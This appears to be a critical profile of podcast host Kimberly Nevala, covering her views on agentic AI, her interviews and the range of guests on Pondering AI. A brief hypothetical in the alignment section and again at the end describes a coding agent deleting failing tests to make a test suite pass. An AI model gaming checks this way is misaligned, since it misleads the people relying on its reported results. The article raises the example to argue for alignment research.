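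Her employer, SAS, defines agentic AI quite differently in the glossary of its 2025 survey report, as autonomous, goal-driven agents that adapt and act independently with minimal human supervision. Among the products that companies sell as agents, Nevala's description fits an insurer's claims process with fixed stages, and the glossary's fits the coding agent better. She limited her claim to agents "as currently defined", which leaves her room to revise it.

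There is good reason to keep the constraints. Bryan Harris, the chief technology officer of SAS, told Gibson that error rates for state-of-the-art agents can exceed 25% on complex tasks, though he cited no test. An agent with a 30% error rate would still complete seven out of ten complex tasks. Such an agent is far too unreliable to approve mortgages unchecked, but it can do enough that a company can't assume it will do only what somebody planned.

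Alignment matters to Nevala's own aims here. If the programmer tells the agent to make all the tests pass, it might delete the ones that fail. A rule against deleting tests would prevent this, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and the agent may find another unforeseen shortcut. The more freedom an agent has to choose its steps, the more its behaviour depends on the tendencies it acquired in training, which alignment researchers study. Nevala had already warned about agents that succeed in the wrong context, which is much the same problem. She can hold people responsible for an agent and still want researchers to work on its tendencies.

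Calling AI systems inanimate doesn't settle whether people can control them, either. In the October column she added that agentic systems are not "self-actualizing or propagating", but inanimate software can propagate. In 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, copied itself across thousands of computers much faster than he had intended. A court later convicted him, holding him responsible for a program he had lost control of.

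Nevala does not appear to have written about AI systems seizing power from people or about humanity losing control of AI. She came closest in her September 2026 column for DBTA, where she asked what a company should do if AI systems are too complicated to control reasonably but too powerful to do without. She suspected that vagueness about what AI is may sometimes be intentional. This is a reasonable suspicion about how vendors sell AI, but it doesn't settle whether some systems really are that hard to control.

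The subject may have come up on her podcast episode of 28 October 2026, with Chris Marshall of IDC. According to Audible's notes, the topics they discussed included whether full AI autonomy should ever be the goal and whether AI can provide guardrails for AI. The notes don't give her answer to either question.

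## What does she do as host of Pondering AI?

Nevala interviews people who build, study, sell or criticise AI systems, usually one at a time, and the podcast publishes transcripts. The first episode came out on 14 April 2021, according to *Pondering AI*, the show's entry in Pod Engine's podcast directory. By late November 2026, that entry credited her with 107 episodes.

The show was first released in seasons and now comes out about every two weeks. Five episodes from the summer of 2025 lasted between 47 and 60 minutes, according to PodcastAI's *Pondering AI*. Nevala has also recorded short "capsule" episodes, in which earlier guests return to discuss recent events and what they expect next. The first twelve came out at the end of 2023 under the title "12 Days of Pondering AI".

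*Pondering AI*'s website introduces the podcast with "SAS presents", and its listing on the app Castbox carries a SAS copyright line. A SAS employee hosts the show and the company promotes it, so it isn't independent, although SAS states that the presenters' opinions are their own. The size of the audience is unclear. On its page for the show, SAS advertises an average rating of 4.8 on Apple Podcasts, but Pod Engine found only 19 American ratings there.

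### Asking how an idea would work

Nevala's most useful habit as an interviewer is to ask what a guest's ideal would require of people at work. In the second-season episode *The Case for Humanizing Technology with David Ryan Polgar*, from 2021, she interviewed Polgar, a lawyer who had founded the non-profit All Tech Is Human. He argued that the future of technology is not predetermined, and that people affected by a technology should have a say in creating it. He also said that responsible AI needs "unicorns" who combine psychology, law, history and technical knowledge.

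Nevala asked whether one person had to supply all these perspectives or only had to be open to working with others who had them. Polgar answered "both", but then described a specialist, such as a psychologist, who knows enough about other fields to work with the people in them. Such a specialist is much easier to hire than someone who has all the perspectives.

Later Nevala imagined a listener who had heard about co-creation, diverse perspectives and systems thinking, and wanted to know "How do I actually do that?" Polgar said that a company needs both committed leaders and employees with the power to act, and that it should admit it will make mistakes. Nevala called this a great note to end on. The advice is sound, but the listener still wouldn't know what steps to take.

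Nevala pressed harder in May 2025, when she interviewed Ravit Dotan, a philosopher who advises companies on AI ethics. Dotan had just finished a 32-participant study of how companies' actions differ from what they say about AI ethics. In large companies, she said, the review process could be so burdensome that teams avoided it by describing a new feature as part of an older one. Some small companies did careful work but didn't write any of it down, so the work might lapse as they grew. At one company, somebody had written an ethics document purely for show.

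Nevala wondered whether some tension between the people who build a product and the people who check it might be healthy. Dotan thought the trouble came from setting up ethics teams as "stoppers", and suggested starting with the few departments that care most. Nevala agreed. In her years as a management consultant, she had found it worked to begin with a small practical project and then adapt what the organisation learned for other departments.

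Dotan also planned to study whether companies with more ethical leaders do better. Nevala asked how anyone could measure that, because a company might treat efficiency as its guiding value and live up to it perfectly. Dotan replied that researchers already use a questionnaire in which employees report, for example, whether their manager frequently asks what the right thing to do is. That gives Dotan a scale but doesn't answer Nevala's objection, because a manager could ask what is right at every meeting and always conclude that it is whatever costs least. Nevala said this was interesting and moved on to small companies.

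### Questions for people who aren't engineers

Nevala asks some questions because other people keep asking her them. In the June 2025 episode *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, she introduced Burkov, who writes machine learning textbooks, as a Ukrainian footballer, which is how chatbots had repeatedly and wrongly described him.

Burkov argued that users can't know in advance whether a language model will save them time, because its developer won't disclose what data it was trained on. He had used one to build a translation app in a weekend, but he expected much worse results if he asked for code to control unusual hardware, since little such code is online.

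Nevala asked Burkov to explain to a non-technical audience why a summary sometimes includes something the document never mentioned. Burkov said that a model writes one word at a time, choosing partly by chance among likely words, and that each choice depends on both the document and what the model has already written. If it happens to write "tomato" where the document has "potato", it has to keep writing about tomatoes. He added that reasoning models do better because they can try several versions before they answer.

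She also raised what people call the expert paradox. Someone must already know a subject to notice when a model's answer is made up, which undermines many claims about productivity. Burkov agreed that experts benefit most, but he thought an answer with an 80% or 90% chance of being right was often better than none if little depended on it.

He was more dismissive of AI agents. He said that if a company asked one to find a replacement part for a tractor, it would almost certainly buy a part for a BMW. Nevala concluded that all his earlier cautions also applied to agents, and then they ran out of time. Agents have improved a great deal since that 2025 conversation, so his estimate is out of date, but Nevala could have asked him then what it was based on.

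### Where she gives her own view

Nevala's questions are weak evidence of what she believes, because she often raises objections on other people's behalf. The views she states as her own are more reliable evidence. For example, she told Dotan that she had "developed a bit of an allergy" to comparing the performance of people and AI systems. She said that a calculator does sums faster than she can, but that this doesn't show why its speed is useful or wanted.

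In a 2026 episode of Pondering AI, Nevala told Taka Ariga, a former chief AI officer at the US government's personnel agency, that one sign of good governance is an organisation's ability to say no. Ariga agreed. He had earlier worked at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and a study there found that the office could bring at most one new software product into full use. He thought having 30 or 40 prototypes around was probably a good example of wasteful spending.

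Nevala was at her most combative in the Pondering AI episode *AI Literacy Is Not All We Need with Mel Sellick*, also from 2026. She said a paper by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had found that users undermine their own autonomy. She then criticised the "hubris" of a company whose systems, she said, encourage that behaviour by design. She did not support this serious charge. Sellick, an applied psychologist, said the paper had annoyed her too, but that Anthropic had the best reputation among researchers of most of the big technology companies for keeping safety teams.

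Sellick argued that besides knowing how AI works, people need to notice when they are upset, form a view before asking a chatbot for one, and keep talking to other people. She objected to systems designed for a user who is always calm and aware of their biases, because no such person exists. Nevala said that students she had met on recent campus visits often talked about whether they trusted themselves enough to disagree with a chatbot, and that this particularly worried her.

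Nevala was more sceptical about Sellick's suggestion that AI is now a third participant in human life, alongside the individual and society. She asked why AI wasn't just another institution, or something that influences people through the institutions they already have. Sellick said she hadn't decided. Nevala then asked how people could discuss the effects of AI without assuming that it must keep developing along its present path. Sellick agreed that the path was not inevitable, but pointed out that people often have no choice about things like how a lender scores their credit.

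Guests sometimes disagree with Nevala as well. Christina Colclough, who used to work for the trade union movement and now advises on workplace technology, returned for one of the capsule episodes. She wanted companies that disrupt an occupation to have obligations to the people they displace. Nevala remarked that people who say society has survived such changes before are rarely the ones about to suffer, and asked whether society should plan to prevent the pain this time. Colclough agreed only in part. She thought this change was fundamentally different because digital systems also turn what people do into measurements that affect whether they get a job or a mortgage.

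### From an interview to a column

The November 2025 column on agents shows how Nevala uses what she learns from guests. In the months before it appeared, she interviewed Maximilian Vogel on Pondering AI. Vogel, whose firm builds agentic systems for businesses, advised companies to look for "mule" jobs, dull, frequent tasks with answers that somebody can check, and to leave the "unicorn" jobs alone.

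Vogel said his firm learned this after first looking for processes that an agent could handle completely. The only ones it found were so orderly that they hardly needed AI. The firm then began to aim for agents that could complete about 80% of cases and get at least 99% of those right. Out of 1,000 insurance claims, it might give the agent 850 and expect about 50 back, leaving 800 completed claims with at most eight mistakes. The agent would handle claims for a few hundred dollars of damage, and people would handle claims such as a burned-down house.

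Getting the agent to hand cases back was hard because the model almost always reported that it was confident when Vogel's firm asked. The firm had to train it to report less confidence in particular situations, such as when an email contained several customer numbers but the system needed one. For roughly the first three months, a person also approved everything before it left the client's company.

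Nevala's best question was why Vogel's systems use a language model at all if they choose replies from a list of approved messages. The list is meant to prevent customers from talking the model into giving refunds. Vogel said the model reads the customer's message, works out what kind of case it is and extracts the details. Ordinary software can then select the reply.

In her column, Nevala kept the insurance example and the 80% figure but used the figure slightly differently. Vogel's 80% was the share of cases the system finished by itself, whereas Nevala's was the share of claims a company should give to the system, which would finish most of them. Her target is more cautious, and a reader who missed the difference could expect too much from an agent.

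Nevala questioned some of what Vogel told her. He thought of an agent as a new colleague, partly because it communicates with the team by email and tickets. Nevala objected that calling software a colleague leads people to make assumptions about what it can do, and the column's description of agents as automated workflows fits her objection. She also pointed out that employees learn to handle difficult cases by starting with simple ones, so automation may remove the work they learn from. Vogel had admitted that junior jobs were in danger and that he had no solution. Both times, Nevala left the subject for another day. It is a pity she didn't pursue at least one of them then, with a guest whose clients often automate to spend less on wages.

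### Criticising vendors on a vendor's podcast

Guests criticise the technology industry on the show, sometimes severely. In the first-season episode *Humanity in AI with Renée Cummings*, Cummings, a criminologist, warned that governments and big technology companies depend on each other in ways that put pressure on regulation. Burkov said that chief executives and investors made up their predictions about which professions AI would replace. Dotan accused developers of large models of pretending that only users are responsible for harm. According to Castbox's *Pondering AI*, Masheika Allgood discussed the environmental effects of very large data centres.

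In her first interview on Pondering AI, in April 2023, Colclough said that the big consultancies had promoted digital technology with promises of productivity, although growth in workers' productivity had slowed. She also said that industry dominates the bodies that write technical standards, and asked whether governments are privatising regulation if they let those bodies decide which AI systems may be sold. Nevala let her make these arguments at length.

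Most of this criticism is about other companies, though. Colclough's complaint about measuring people comes closest to applying to SAS, because banks and insurers use analytics software for this, but she didn't name the company. Polgar, Dotan, Burkov, Sellick and Vogel didn't discuss SAS's products, and Nevala didn't ask them to. Dotan would have been an ideal person to ask how a customer could tell whether SAS's work on ethics affects what it sells.

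### Who comes on the show, and who doesn't

After Nevala's 96th episode, Pondering AI's *Creators and Guests* listed 82 people besides her. The table groups them by main field, based on their job titles or, where those are vague, the subject of the interview.

| Main field | Guests |
|---|---|
| Ethics, philosophy and responsible AI | 21 |
| Business and strategy | 15 |
| Data science, computing and engineering | 15 |
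| Design, arts and media | 9 |
| Public policy and the public sector | 8 |
| Education, psychology and social science | 7 |
| Law | 3 |
| Labour and the future of work | 3 |
| No job title given | 1 |

Some guests could go in two groups. Matthew Scherer, for example, is a lawyer but counts under labour because he works on workers' rights. The list also omits at least one earlier guest, Allgood. The next 11 episodes featured ten new people and covered subjects including legal AI, synthetic media and disability. Overall, the show still has many ethicists and a good number of people from business and computing.

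Three of the guests worked for Intel, and others came from Microsoft, IBM and large consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so these developers had no chance to reply, although the guests criticise their chatbots most often. An engineer from one of them might have disputed Burkov's account of agents or told Nevala whether she was right about what Anthropic designs its systems to encourage.

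Few of Nevala's guests are on the receiving end of AI systems, either. Nearly all of them study AI, sell it or give advice about it. In her capsule episode, Colclough said that if an algorithm matches unemployed people with jobs, they or an organisation representing them should have a say in how well it works. Scherer and Colclough can speak up for workers, but a guest whose shifts are set by an algorithm would probably raise different complaints.

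No guest's job title mentions technical alignment or catastrophic risk, and the subject has mostly come up when someone was dismissing it. In the first episode, Michael Kanaan, who had led work on AI for the US Air Force, said that "evil-minded machine intent to destroy us" was not what to worry about. Polgar joked about robots that become conscious and turn people into pets. Both were rejecting a weak version of the concern, since a coding agent can delete failing tests without being malicious or conscious. Someone who tests AI systems for this kind of failure would be a good guest, and Nevala could ask how often it happens and what a company should do about it.
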